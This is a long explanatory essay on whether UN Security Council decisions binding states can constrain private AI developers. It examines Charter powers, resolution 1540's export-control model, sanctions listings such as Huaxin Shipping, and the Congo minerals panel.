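# The UN Security Council and Private AI Developers: Can Obligations on States Constrain Companies?

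## What the Security Council can order, and of whom

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council is the only UN body that can give orders to all 193 member states on matters of peace and security.

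Private companies build and hold the most capable AI systems, but they are not UN member states. Whether an order to a state can still change what these companies do depends first on what the Council may order.

### The power to compel

Five articles of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, matter most here. Under Article 24, member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and accept that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Decisions made by fifteen governments therefore bind every member state, including the 178 without a seat on the Council.

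Under Article 39, which opens the Charter's chapter on enforcement (Chapter VII), the Council must determine that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" before it orders enforcement measures. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of armed force, such as a full or partial break in economic relations, transport or communications. Article 41's list is not exhaustive, and the Council has since imposed asset freezes and travel bans on named people. Article 42 covers the use of force. A substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it (the veto).

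Article 103 gives a state's obligations under the Charter priority over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. This rule affected Libya in 1992, when it had a case before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, over the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted resolution 748, which imposed measures on Libya and called on all states to apply them despite any rights or obligations they had under other agreements. Article 103 covers only conflicts between international agreements, so a national statute that conflicts with a Council decision remains in force until the state changes it.

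The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term well beyond the wars between states that the drafters had in mind. The Institut de Droit International (2017), an association of international lawyers, described the Council's Article 39 power to identify such threats as discretionary, and counted terrorism and the possession of weapons of mass destruction by non-state bodies among the newer ones. Nothing in the Charter's text, then, prevents a finding that AI threatens the peace, but the Council lacks a worked-out idea of when AI would meet the test. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists this as one of five gaps that leave the Council poorly equipped to deal with the technology. Presumably the Council would have to decide whether the threat lay in a particular model, a kind of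 misuse or the conduct of a company, and each choice would point to a different order.

Governments have argued for decades over whether the Council can bind states without first finding a threat to the peace. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, in a dispute about South Africa's presence in Namibia, that the duty in Article 25 is not confined to enforcement action under Chapter VII. Britain and France rejected that reading. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the New York organisation Security Council Report, supports the Court, partly because the conference that drafted the Charter voted down an amendment that would have narrowed Article 25. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because even on the Court's reading, sanctions need Chapter VII. Any duty backed by sanctions therefore has to start from a threat to the peace.

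In practice, a paragraph's verb is a better guide to whether it is binding than the chapter of the UN Charter the resolution cites. "Decides" signals an order, "urges" and "invites" signal advice, and "calls upon" can signal either. One resolution can contain both orders and advice. In 2008, for example, the Council tightened its sanctions on Iran and in the same text called on states to "exercise vigilance" over public financial support for trade with the country, which Security Council Report reads as non-mandatory. Members sometimes leave the wording vague in order to reach agreement, and only the Council itself can give an authoritative interpretation afterwards. Ambiguity matters a good deal when a duty is meant to become national law, since an official who has to freeze somebody's bank account has a stronger legal basis if the resolution explicitly cites Chapter VII.

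### What a meeting can produce

A binding decision is the strongest measure the Council can adopt, and in practice it comes in a resolution. A resolution can also contain only recommendations. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice, argued that even a recommendation creates a slight duty, since a state must consider it in good faith. The state may still decline to follow it.

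A presidential statement ranks below a resolution. The Council's president reads it out in a public meeting on behalf of the members. The United Nations table *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council* lists consensus as the usual way of adopting one. This makes a presidential statement harder to get than a resolution in one respect, because a single elected member can hold it up. A press statement also needs consensus, but the president reads it to journalists outside any formal meeting, and it is not a decision of the Council.

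Commentators disagree about whether a presidential statement can bind anyone. Security Council Report looked for one that members clearly meant to be binding and found none. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard book on Council procedure, argue that it can in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* (2016). They point out that the Charter refers only to "decisions" and prescribes no form for them, so a text's content should determine its force. Their examples include a January 2015 statement demanding that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram cease hostilities and release the people it had abducted.

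Sievers and Daws are probably right about form, but their examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Most are demands on armed groups and other parties to a conflict, and it is unclear whether the Council can legally bind an armed group by any kind of text. None shows the Council using a statement to make every state pass a law. Sievers and Daws also accept that members put most mandatory provisions into resolutions, which are widely considered more authoritative.

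Very often a meeting produces nothing except a record of what members said.

### Who may speak, and in what kind of room

The format of a Security Council meeting affects who may speak and whether the Council can take decisions. *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the Council's guide to its working methods, describes the formal types. In an "open debate", any UN member state may ask to take part. In a "debate", the only states outside the Council that may take part are those with a direct concern or special interest in the subject. In a "briefing", invited speakers inform the Council, and its members may then make statements. Private meetings are closed to the public and the press. All of these are formal meetings, in which the Council can take decisions.

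The Council has informal meeting formats because members cannot always agree to hold a formal meeting, or do not want to. The best known, the Arria-formula meeting, dates from March 1992, when a Croatian priest wanted to tell the Council about the violence he had seen in Bosnia. Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador and that month's Council president, could find no formal way to hear him, so he invited the other members to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. A single Council member can still convene such a meeting, which usually produces no record or outcome, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020). There were 22 in 2019, more than in any earlier year.

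An informal interactive dialogue is a conversation, normally closed, between Council members and invited participants, chaired by the Council president. The Council held one on practical uses of AI on 2 September 2026.

Outsiders who do not represent a state take part in formal Security Council meetings under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure. The rule says the Council may invite UN officials or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose" to give it information or other assistance. That wording does not exclude the head of a company. The president normally proposes the speakers and nobody objects. If a member objects, the Council can vote. The invitation is a procedural question, so it needs nine votes and no permanent member can veto it.

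The Council rarely refuses to hear a briefer proposed under rule 39. In *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, Sievers and Daws (2020) counted only two rejections before October 2020. That month, Russia proposed inviting José Bustani, a former head of the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, to speak at a meeting on Syria. The proposal failed, with three votes in favour, six against and six abstentions. The Russian ambassador then read out Bustani's remarks as part of his own speech.

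A member can also try to block the meeting itself. In March 2018 Russia objected to the agenda of a meeting called only to hear the UN's human rights chief on Syria, and the agenda received eight of the nine votes it needed. Members immediately arranged an informal "Arria-formula" meeting instead. So it is hard to keep a speaker away from the Council altogether if even one member wants to hear them. But a person who briefs the Council under rule 39 has no vote and takes on no legal duty by speaking.

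### Why an AI company is not an addressee

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its host state, the state whose law governs it because it is based or operates there, can regulate its shareholders, staff, computers and contracts. The company cannot join the UN, because Article 4 opens membership only to states, so it has not made the promise in Article 25, by which UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

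The Council ordinarily directs its orders at states, but it has often made demands of other bodies too. In the 1990s it demanded that UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, accept the results of an election. When UNITA kept fighting, the Council imposed an arms and petroleum embargo on it. Security Council Report found no consensus on whether such demands legally bind their targets, and the Charter does not address the question. Some worry about the steady growth of the Council's powers, while others find it odd to treat years of demands on UNITA or the Taliban as merely political. The embargo did not depend on the answer, because the duty to stop selling weapons and fuel fell on states.

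UNITA was also a party to a war. A software company that sells subscriptions and obeys its national law is much less like the actors the Council has usually commanded. The legally secure way for the Council to get something from such a company is to place an obligation on its host state. The whole state owes that duty, because the Charter binds "states" rather than governments. A parliament that refuses to legislate, or a court that refuses to apply the resulting law, can therefore put its country in breach just as a minister can.

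### Four links, and four views of them

A state-mediated obligation is a duty that the Council places on states and that states must then impose on private persons through national law. It works only if four steps, or links, all succeed: the Council adopts the duty, the state enacts it in national law, the state enforces that law, and the company changes its conduct.

An asset freeze shows how a Council decision reaches a private company through national law. The Council decides that every state shall freeze the money of certain people and puts their names on a list. A state then makes it an offence for anyone on its territory to handle that money. Its financial regulator checks whether banks comply and fines those that do not. At the bank, a clerk or software matches a customer to a name on the list and blocks the account. The bank has probably never read the resolution. It acts because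 national law requires it to, and if it releases the money, it breaks national law, not the Charter. If any step fails, for example because the state never passes the statute or the regulator never checks, the account's owner can still spend the money.

If an AI developer is based in the United States or China, its host state can veto the Security Council resolution that would create the duty.

There are four main views of what the Council can do about AI companies, and they differ largely over which links will hold.

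- The Council should bind companies through states, on the model of resolution 1540, the 2004 resolution that obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Supporters think that all four links can hold for AI. Critics attack each of them, enforcement and company conduct above all.

- The Council should act on companies directly, by naming them on sanctions lists or by setting standards for the checks they make on their own operations and suppliers. The doubt here is about enactment and enforcement, since a state may be slow to write general rules against its own firms and slower to apply them. A listing does not escape those links entirely, because states still have to carry out the freeze.

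- The Council should bring companies into the chamber to brief it. People who favour this tend to expect no binding duty on AI soon, so they dispute the adoption link, and they hope to influence company conduct without any law in between.

- The Council should leave AI companies to national governments and other forums. This view also disputes adoption, either because the permanent members will not agree or because the Council is the wrong place to write such rules, and it holds that states can enact and enforce rules for AI without an order from New York. Some Council members already lean this way: Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a group that would rather see the subject in the General Assembly and specialised bodies.

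## The case for binding companies through states: resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 is a working precedent for binding companies through states. On 28 April 2004, the Council used it to order every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. The resolution gives no orders to companies, but it matters to manufacturers, freight firms, brokers and banks because private suppliers were a large part of the problem that prompted it.

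### Suppliers that broke no local law

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, confessed on television in February 2004 to running a network that supplied other countries' nuclear programmes. That April, the broadcaster RFE/RL named North Korea and Libya as customers. Much of the trade was in parts for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium, and much of it went through ordinary businesses. Middlemen in Dubai took orders and arranged shipping, and workshops in other countries made components from drawings they received.

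In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship, the BBC China, and found centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian engineering company. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian police found no wrongdoing by the company, and Malaysia had no general law at the time requiring a licence to export such goods.

The existing treaties did little about this. They bound states, and their memberships and provisions differed. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls the result a patchwork. A government could comply fully with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while a workshop on its territory filled an order for centrifuge parts. Stricter laws in a few industrial countries did not solve the problem either, because a buyer who could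 not get a licence in one country could order from another that did not require one.

In 2003 the United States started the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments cooperate to stop suspicious shipments. It was voluntary, and states joined by invitation. Participants could intercept a cargo at sea, but the initiative did not make the factory's work illegal.

The best argument for going through the Council is that its decisions bind all states on the day of the vote. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, often after years of negotiation, and the states with the weakest controls may be the last to join.

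The process began before Khan's confession. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, traces the resolution to President George W. Bush's speech to the General Assembly in 2003. The five permanent members were already discussing an American draft that December. Their stated concern was terrorism, after the attacks of September 2001. The Khan affair made it much harder to argue that private proliferation was hypothetical.

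### What the text requires

The Council acted under Chapter VII and affirmed that the spread of these weapons threatens international peace. The first five paragraphs of the final text, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), open with a form of "Decides". After the vote, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, pointed out that only these five create binding duties and that the sponsors had grouped them together at his request.

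Paragraph 1 bars states themselves from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and other systems that deliver them.

Paragraph 2 covers private persons by requiring states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to do these things. The ban must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. A footnote defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities within the resolution's scope.

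The definition of a non-state actor depends on what someone is doing and on whose authority. Khan ran a government laboratory, but if he sold centrifuge technology without his government's authority, as Pakistan maintained, he was a non-state actor in making those sales. A private arms manufacturer working on a lawful government contract falls outside the definition, although it is plainly not a state. The American delegate read the term the same way in the Council's open debate, describing non-state actors as "those not authorized by the State". Paragraph 2 therefore does not target companies in general, and each government decides which of them may do what.

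Paragraph 3 is the most important for companies. It requires states to adopt four kinds of domestic controls to prevent proliferation. First, they must account for sensitive items and keep them secure in production, use, storage and transport. Second, they must physically protect these items. Third, they must use border controls and policing to combat illicit trafficking and brokering (arranging a sale between other parties). Fourth, they must control exports, transit and re-export, and the related financing and transport; check end users; and set criminal or civil penalties.

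Paragraph 3 is deliberately not limited to non-state actors. Brazil had wanted the draft to avoid the word "non-proliferation" and speak only of keeping weapons from non-state actors. Spain, a co-sponsor, objected that states proliferate too. The sponsors' wording fits the Khan case better on this point, because the customer for the Malaysian parts was the Libyan government and a rule limited to sales to terrorists would not have covered the sale.

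The controls apply to weapons and to "related materials". A footnote to the resolution defines these as "materials, equipment and technology covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", or that states have put on national control lists, if they "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons or their delivery systems. The controls therefore cover drawings and know-how as well as physical goods. When the Council renewed the Committee's mandate in 2011, it stressed the need to control "intangible transfers", such as sending technical files abroad.

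The resolution has no control list of its own. Peru complained in 2004 that this could lead to conflicting interpretations, and the definition does rely on documents written elsewhere. The most detailed lists come from groups of exporting countries such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear-related goods. Pakistan, which was not a member, refused to accept that the group's lists applied automatically to outsiders. Paragraph 6 recognises that national control lists are useful and calls on states to develop them "when necessary", which leaves the matter unsettled.

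The word "appropriate" gives states even more discretion. The phrase "appropriate effective" appears in paragraph 2 and in each of the four parts of paragraph 3, and the resolution defines neither word. Presumably a small island state with a busy port and no nuclear industry needs customs checks more than a system for tracking uranium. But a government that would rather do very little can also call a weak law appropriate, and nobody has the job of ruling otherwise. The Stimson Center says that many people have questioned the phrase for this reason, but that exchanging model laws has brought states closer to a shared understanding of it.

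In paragraph 4, the Council "decides" to create the 1540 Committee to follow how states carry out the resolution, but only "calls upon" them to send it a first report within six months. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters the rights and duties of states that have joined the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. The sponsors reassured states outside those treaties by rewording the preamble and paragraph 8(a), which promotes the treaties, to make clear that no state had to join one.

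The resolution refers to companies explicitly only in paragraph 8(d), an advisory provision. It calls on states to find ways to work with "industry" and the public and to inform them "regarding their obligations under such laws". Those laws are national, so even here the resolution assumes that companies' duties come from their own governments.

Governments have taken up this advice to some extent. Germany has hosted industry conferences on the resolution since 2011, which grew into regional meetings known as the Wiesbaden Process. In March 2026 UN staff and the Committee's experts met the head of trade law at the freight company DHL. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports his account that DHL works in more than 220 countries and territories and screens shipments, customers and vendors under central policies that cover all its divisions.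 If that is accurate, a strict rule in one country can affect how the firm behaves in many countries with laxer rules. But DHL checks American and European sanctions lists as well as the UN's, so not all of its screening can be credited to the Council.

### From the resolution to a refused licence

Suppose a company in Ireland makes machine tools, and a trading firm outside the European Union orders a milling machine accurate enough to shape centrifuge parts.

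The Council's order requires Ireland to have export controls, end-user checks and penalties. Ireland meets much of this duty through EU law. The European Commission (2006) proposed a rewrite of the EU's rules on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and said it would enable the Union to meet the standards set by resolution 1540. The resulting law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), cites the resolution in its preamble, including the duty to control transit and brokering. In 2021 the EU replaced that regulation with one that also has "catch-all" controls, which let officials require a licence for unlisted goods.

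High-precision machine tools are on the list, so the company has to apply to Ireland's national export control authority before it ships anything. According to guidance from the University of Limerick (2024), the same duty covers technology, software, technical assistance and know-how related to a listed item, and universities must comply just as commercial exporters do. The company therefore could not avoid the rule by emailing the design instead of shipping the machine.

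Officials then ask who will use the machine, where and for what. In this example they find that the trading firm has no factory and shares an address with a supplier to a missile programme, so they refuse the licence. If the company ships the machine anyway, it commits an offence under Irish law. If the buyer turns to a manufacturer elsewhere in the EU, the authorities there must take the Irish refusal into account. If the company's sales director tries to arrange a purchase from a factory in Asia, the brokering rules may apply to him.

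The Council imposed only a duty here, and the Irish state supplied the licence office, the inspectors and the courts. This is an advantage of the indirect route, because the UN has no customs service or prosecutors and would need decades to build what most governments already have.

This example somewhat overstates the resolution's effect. The 2006 proposal amended an EU regulation from 2000, so an Irish exporter of listed machine tools already needed a licence before the Security Council adopted the resolution. In Europe, the resolution contributed most clearly to the rules on transit and brokering. It added more in countries that had no licensing system. Malaysia, for example, passed a general law on strategic trade in 2010.

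States can also build quite different systems. Kenya's *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026*, published in March 2026, provides for a national control list, a special committee, registration, licences and end-use controls. Even if the Council can get states to pass such laws, that does not show that the laws change what firms do.

### A committee with no penalties

The 1540 Committee has the same fifteen members as the Council and works by consensus. It collects national reports on what each state has done or plans to do to implement the resolution. Its experts turned the resolution's requirements into a standard table, called a matrix, that records the measures a state has in place to meet each obligation. The matrix gives governments a fairly concrete checklist, which the resolution itself does not provide.

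The Committee also tries to match states that request help, for example because they lack trained customs officers, with governments or organisations willing to provide it. It encourages states to write voluntary action plans and name a national contact point, and 157 had done so by March 2026. Preparing a report can make ministries talk to each other, since officials from foreign affairs, trade, finance and health may each hold part of the information needed. The Stimson Center counts this as a benefit in its own right.

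Resolution 1540 sets no sanctions for states that ignore it. During the 2004 debate, the British delegate said that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision. Any permanent member could veto that decision. The 1540 Committee's experts have no agreed mandate even to approach a government that has not asked for their help.

This arrangement is defensible. A government is more willing to admit that its ports are badly guarded if doing so brings training rather than sanctions. France, one of the sponsors, saw the Committee partly as a protection for states, because it would make every decision unanimously. The sponsors were also responding to a widespread fear that Chapter VII would become a pretext for using force.

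The drawback is that the Committee gives states little direction. The Stimson Center notes that the experts are not allowed to tell a state how best to carry out the resolution, and that all the resolution's requirements officially carry equal weight. States have no common way to identify their greatest risk, and they tend to work on whatever they already care about or whatever a donor will fund. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider writing a technical reference guide. The Committee's first voluntary guide, on export controls, was ready only in time for its March 2026 briefing to the Council.

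The Council originally gave the Committee no more than two years. It extended the mandate for two years in 2006 and three in 2008. Resolution 1977 of 2011 added ten years and a group of experts. The pandemic then delayed a review of resolution 1540's implementation, so the Council extended the mandate for short periods. The next long renewal, in 2022, was difficult. Russia proposed a rival draft but withdrew it before the vote (Security Council Report, *Non-Proliferation*, 2022), and members adopted resolution 2663 unanimously.

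The Committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032. Under resolution 2663, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, the Committee should hold its next comprehensive review before December 2027 and another before the mandate comes up for renewal. The Committee agreed in December 2025 on how to run the next review, and it invited states to send updates for their matrices by the end of May 2026.

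The Committee is short of experts as it prepares. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) found that six of the nine expert posts were filled in March. It also described a dispute over how much freedom the experts should have. Their proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. The United States wants looser supervision and has complained that one member's opposition kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia wants the Committee to direct them strictly.

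The Committee also began the year without a chair, because of a dispute over Iran. China and Russia deny that the Council's old sanctions on Iran are back in force, so they would not accept a list of committee chairs that included the Iran sanctions committee, and other members would not leave it out. At the start of July 2026 none of the Council's subsidiary bodies had a chair, the longest such delay since records began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The United States had to give the 1540 Committee's annual briefing in March because it held the Council presidency that month. An obligation that works through states needs somebody to keep asking states about it, and a dispute unrelated to the Committee's work got in the way of that.

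### Was the Council legislating for the world?

Most Council decisions deal with a particular war, country or armed group. Resolution 1540 names no country and has no end date. It imposes general duties on every state, including a duty to pass laws, and this comes close to legislating. The Council had done something similar once before, after the attacks of September 2001, when resolution 1373 required all states to act against the financing of terrorism. By 2004, some governments feared that the Council was making a habit of it.

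More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak when the Council held an open debate on the draft resolution on 22 April 2004. The record, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), shows that speakers disagreed very little about the danger and argued mainly about who should write the rules. Speaking for Iran, Danesh-Yazdi supported action against the threat but questioned the Council's approach in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*.

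Pakistan made the fullest case against the draft. Akram asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation, and he warned against imposing duties that governments and "sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted". He said that five states with nuclear weapons and a veto were poor guardians of non-proliferation. He also argued that there was no legal basis for acting under Chapter VII because the threat was real but not imminent.

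Other states had narrower complaints. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national congresses. Peru wanted to keep the chance to make such rules by treaty, with every country on an equal footing. New Zealand supported the draft's aim but warned against giving the impression that a small group was writing laws for everyone else behind closed doors. India, like Pakistan, had nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It asked who would "monitor the monitors", objecting that the Council would both define the regime and monitor it.

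Supporters had four main replies, and they are not equally good.

All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution, including Pakistan, Algeria and Brazil, which had each criticised the draft. The sponsors had revised it three times, and in the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) Akram credited those revisions with enabling Pakistan to support it. The unanimous vote shows that the critics on the Council could accept the final text. It does not show that all 191 states then in the UN consented, and it is weak evidence of what critics outside the Council thought.

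In one concession to Pakistan, the sponsors added the word "henceforth" to the preamble to make clear that the resolution applied only to the future. The Arms Control Association (2004) attributed this to Pakistan's wish to protect itself from further pressure over Khan's smuggling ring. The resolution therefore did not cover the network that had done most to show why it was needed.

The reply based on Article 25 is stronger as a matter of law. Every UN member agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, and Brazil and Algeria themselves relied on that commitment when they argued that the draft resolution did not need Chapter VII. But the commitment covers only decisions the Charter allows. Algeria, which voted in favour, maintained that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community and that the Council could act here only as an exception.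 Article 25 cannot settle this disagreement over which decisions the Charter allows.

Pakistan's point about imminence was weaker. Article 39 refers to a threat to the peace without specifying how soon the harm must come, and the Council had already treated terrorism as such a threat.

The best reply was that no treaty filled the gap. Even Peru conceded that the existing regime bound only states. Britain argued that only the Council could act quickly enough, and that the world should not wait for a treaty when nobody knew how long the talks would take or whether they would succeed. These arguments explain why governments that disliked the method accepted the result, though they do not prove that the Council had the legal power. Of those governments, the Philippines went furthest, co-sponsoring the resolution six days after its delegate complained that a country with no such weapons would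 carry the same duties as those that made them.

The remaining reply was that states could still choose how to comply. France said that the Council could require states to take the measures but could not take them in their place. Germany described a division of labour in which the Council set goals and each state wrote its own rules. The final wording of paragraph 2, under which states legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", reflects this. It only partly meets Brazil's concern about national congresses, because a country whose congress votes the law down is still in breach.

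States' freedom to choose how to comply was probably the main reason they accepted the resolution, and it is also why the phrase "appropriate effective" is so loose. With a tighter text, companies and officials would have known more clearly what to do, but the resolution would also have looked much more like legislation, and Pakistan, for one, would have found it harder to vote for. Britain also thought a binding resolution would give governments more authority at home to introduce strict controls. A trade minister could tell objecting companies that the country was obliged to impose them.

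Several states that accepted the resolution saw it as temporary. Algeria and Pakistan asked for treaty negotiations to follow, and Akram hoped these would relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". New Zealand called the draft a stopgap and doubted that a Council resolution could ever provide proper verification. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism covers some of the same issues, but no treaty has replaced the resolution across nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments asked to accept a similar "exceptional" measure for AI will have this precedent to consider.

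## The case for acting on companies directly: sanctions lists and due-diligence standards

Under resolution 1540, a company does not have to change anything until its government has written a law and started to apply it. Supporters of acting on companies directly point out that the Council already has quicker methods. It names private firms on sanctions lists, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo it backed a standard for how companies should check where their minerals come from.

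### Can the Council bind anyone but a state?

The International Court of Justice's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), usually known as the Kosovo opinion, is the main support for the claim that Security Council decisions can bind people and groups that are not states. Kosovo's leaders declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, and the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was lawful. The answer depended partly on resolution 1244, by which the Council had placed Kosovo under UN administration in 1999. If the Council had meant that resolution to bind the people who made the declaration, they might have broken it.

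In its Kosovo advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice noted that it was not uncommon for the Council to make demands on non-state actors. Resolution 1199 of 1998, for instance, made four demands of the Kosovo Albanian leadership, including that it pursue its goals only by peaceful means. Whether a demand creates a legal duty depends on whom the Council meant to bind. Judges have to work that out case by case from the resolution's wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles it cites and the surrounding circumstances. The Court concluded that resolution 1244 did not prohibit Kosovo's declaration of independence.

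This test does not exclude companies, because it depends on the Council's intention and not on the kind of body addressed. A resolution that cited Chapter VII and "decided" that a named AI developer must do something would probably pass it. But the opinion is weaker support for binding companies than it seems, because the Court never explained why a body that has not joined the UN must obey the Council. The Court's examples are also political leaders and armed groups, which governments often cannot control, whereas an AI developer has a host state.

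The Council's drafting reflects this difference. Resolution 1952 of 2010, printed in full in the United Nations' *Renewing Arms Embargo on Democratic Republic of Congo* (2010), demands in its preamble that armed groups in eastern Congo, including the Lord's Resistance Army, "immediately lay down their arms". It addresses companies that buy Congolese minerals only through governments, calling on states to urge them to exercise due diligence.

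### How a shipping company gets onto a list

Designation, or listing, avoids this legal problem, because the duty to freeze a company's assets or restrict its dealings falls on states.

Huaxin Shipping, a Hong Kong firm, managed a cargo ship called the Asia Bridge 1. In October 2017, Huaxin told the ship to prepare to enter the North Korean port of Nampo and load coal for Vietnam, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Adds 22 Entries to Its Sanctions List* (2018). The instructions to the master included covering the ship's name with canvas while in port. The Council had already banned North Korean coal exports.

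A listing starts with a proposal, usually from a government that has intelligence on the company. The proposal has to fit criteria the Council has already set. For North Korea, these cover anyone who supports the country's programmes for nuclear weapons, missiles or other weapons of mass destruction, and anyone who helps to evade the sanctions. In late February 2018, the United States proposed listing 27 shipping companies, 33 ships and one Taiwanese businessman.

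The proposal then goes to a sanctions committee, which works by consensus among the Council's fifteen members, as the 1540 Committee does. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) describes the usual procedure. Members receive the proposal in writing, and it passes if nobody objects within five working days. Any member can place a hold on it, normally for up to six months. Michelle Nichols of Reuters reported that China delayed the American proposal on 2 March and gave no reason. On 29 March the United States circulated a shorter list, and the committee approved it the next day. It named 21 companies, including Huaxin, and five of the 21 were based in China. Huaxin had no right to a hearing at any point.

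States take the last step, which is to impose the freeze. Britain's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022), a notice to businesses, still listed Huaxin as subject to an asset freeze four years later and told firms to check whether they held any of the company's money.

Such a freeze can depend heavily on national or regional law. After the Security Council added twelve names to the North Korea list in August 2017, Britain's sanctions office, OFSI (2017), warned that the British freeze on them would lapse within a month unless the European Union listed them too. The EU adopts its own legal act for each new UN name, as the Council of the EU did for Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping company that the UN had listed in July 2014.

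The Ocean Maritime Management case also shows that enforcement can reach companies the UN has not listed. In July 2013 Panama stopped one of the company's ships and found missile systems and two MiG-21 fighter aircraft under 10,500 tonnes of sugar. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee Designates Entity Subject to Measures Imposed by Resolution 1718* (2014) cites this shipment as the reason for listing the company. Three days before the seizure, a Singapore firm called Chinpo Shipping had paid about $72,000 for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal. The UN never listed Chinpo, but Singapore prosecuted it, which 38 North's *Thanks to the Banks* (2015) called a rare step.

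According to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Chinpo Shipping Co (Pte) Ltd v Public Prosecutor* (2017), Chinpo made 605 transfers, worth more than $40 million, between 2009 and 2013 for Ocean Maritime Management and other North Korean bodies that had trouble using banks. The trial judge fined the company S$180,000 for breaking the North Korea sanctions and for sending money abroad for others without a licence. On the sanctions charge, prosecutors did not have to prove that Chinpo knew what the money might support, although the company could have avoided conviction by showing that it had taken proper care.

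Chinpo, which had moved millions of dollars for North Korean shippers, appealed. It argued that the cargo was conventional weaponry, while the Singapore regulation, which borrowed its language from a Council resolution, covered only help for nuclear and similar programmes. The High Court overturned the sanctions conviction, leaving only the conviction for transferring money without a licence. The title of Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinpo Shipping Case Implodes* reflects how people who follow proliferation took the result.

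Many governments do not tell the Council what they have done to carry out its resolutions. By August 2018, 110 of the UN's 193 member states had reported on how they were carrying out the North Korea resolution of March 2016. Only 60 had reported on the one from December 2017, though they had had less time to do so.

### Naming companies in the Congo

The Council has also put pressure on companies without freezing assets. During the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, armed groups and foreign armies paid for much of their fighting with gold, diamonds and coltan, an ore whose metal is used in electronic components. The Council had an expert panel, a small team of outside specialists, investigate the trade and report back.

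In October 2002 the Congo panel asked for financial restrictions on 29 companies and 54 individuals, according to UN Wire's *Senior African Officials, Multinationals Implicated In Exploitation* (2002). An annex to the panel's report (United Nations, 2002) named 85 companies that the panel believed had broken a voluntary code of business ethics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The annex included Barclays, De Beers, Anglo American and Bayer, as well as makers of electronic parts several steps removed from any Congolese mine. The panel listed about a third of the 85 as based in countries that had not signed the code.

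The Council did not impose the restrictions. It told the panel to talk to the companies, check its findings and publish the companies' replies. A year later, the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2003 from the Secretary-General* (2003) reported the results. Of the 157 companies and individuals the panel had named, 119 had responded, and the panel considered 61 of these cases resolved. Some banks had closed accounts the panel had identified and promised to tighten their checks on new customers. Diamond importers in Europe and North America had stopped dealing with Congolese suppliers that could not show their stones came from legitimate sources. Mining firms had cancelled contracts with former officials they had hired to help get licences.

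This is fairly good evidence that publicity alone, without any new law, can change what companies do, at least when they have investors and a reputation to lose. But the panel was judging its own work, and it counted cases as "resolved" both when firms changed their behaviour and when they persuaded the panel that they had been running a responsible business all along. The panel referred another 18 companies to officials in Belgium, Germany and Britain, most often because the company denied that there was a problem. Another 38 of the parties it named never replied. The panel could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and it named companies on a standard of "reasonableness" well short of what a court would need to convict.

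Resolution 1952 turned this experience into a standard by backing guidelines on due diligence, which for a company means checking its own operations and suppliers for harm. Under the guidelines, an importer should set up management systems for due diligence, identify and respond to risks in its supply chain, pay for independent audits and publish its findings.

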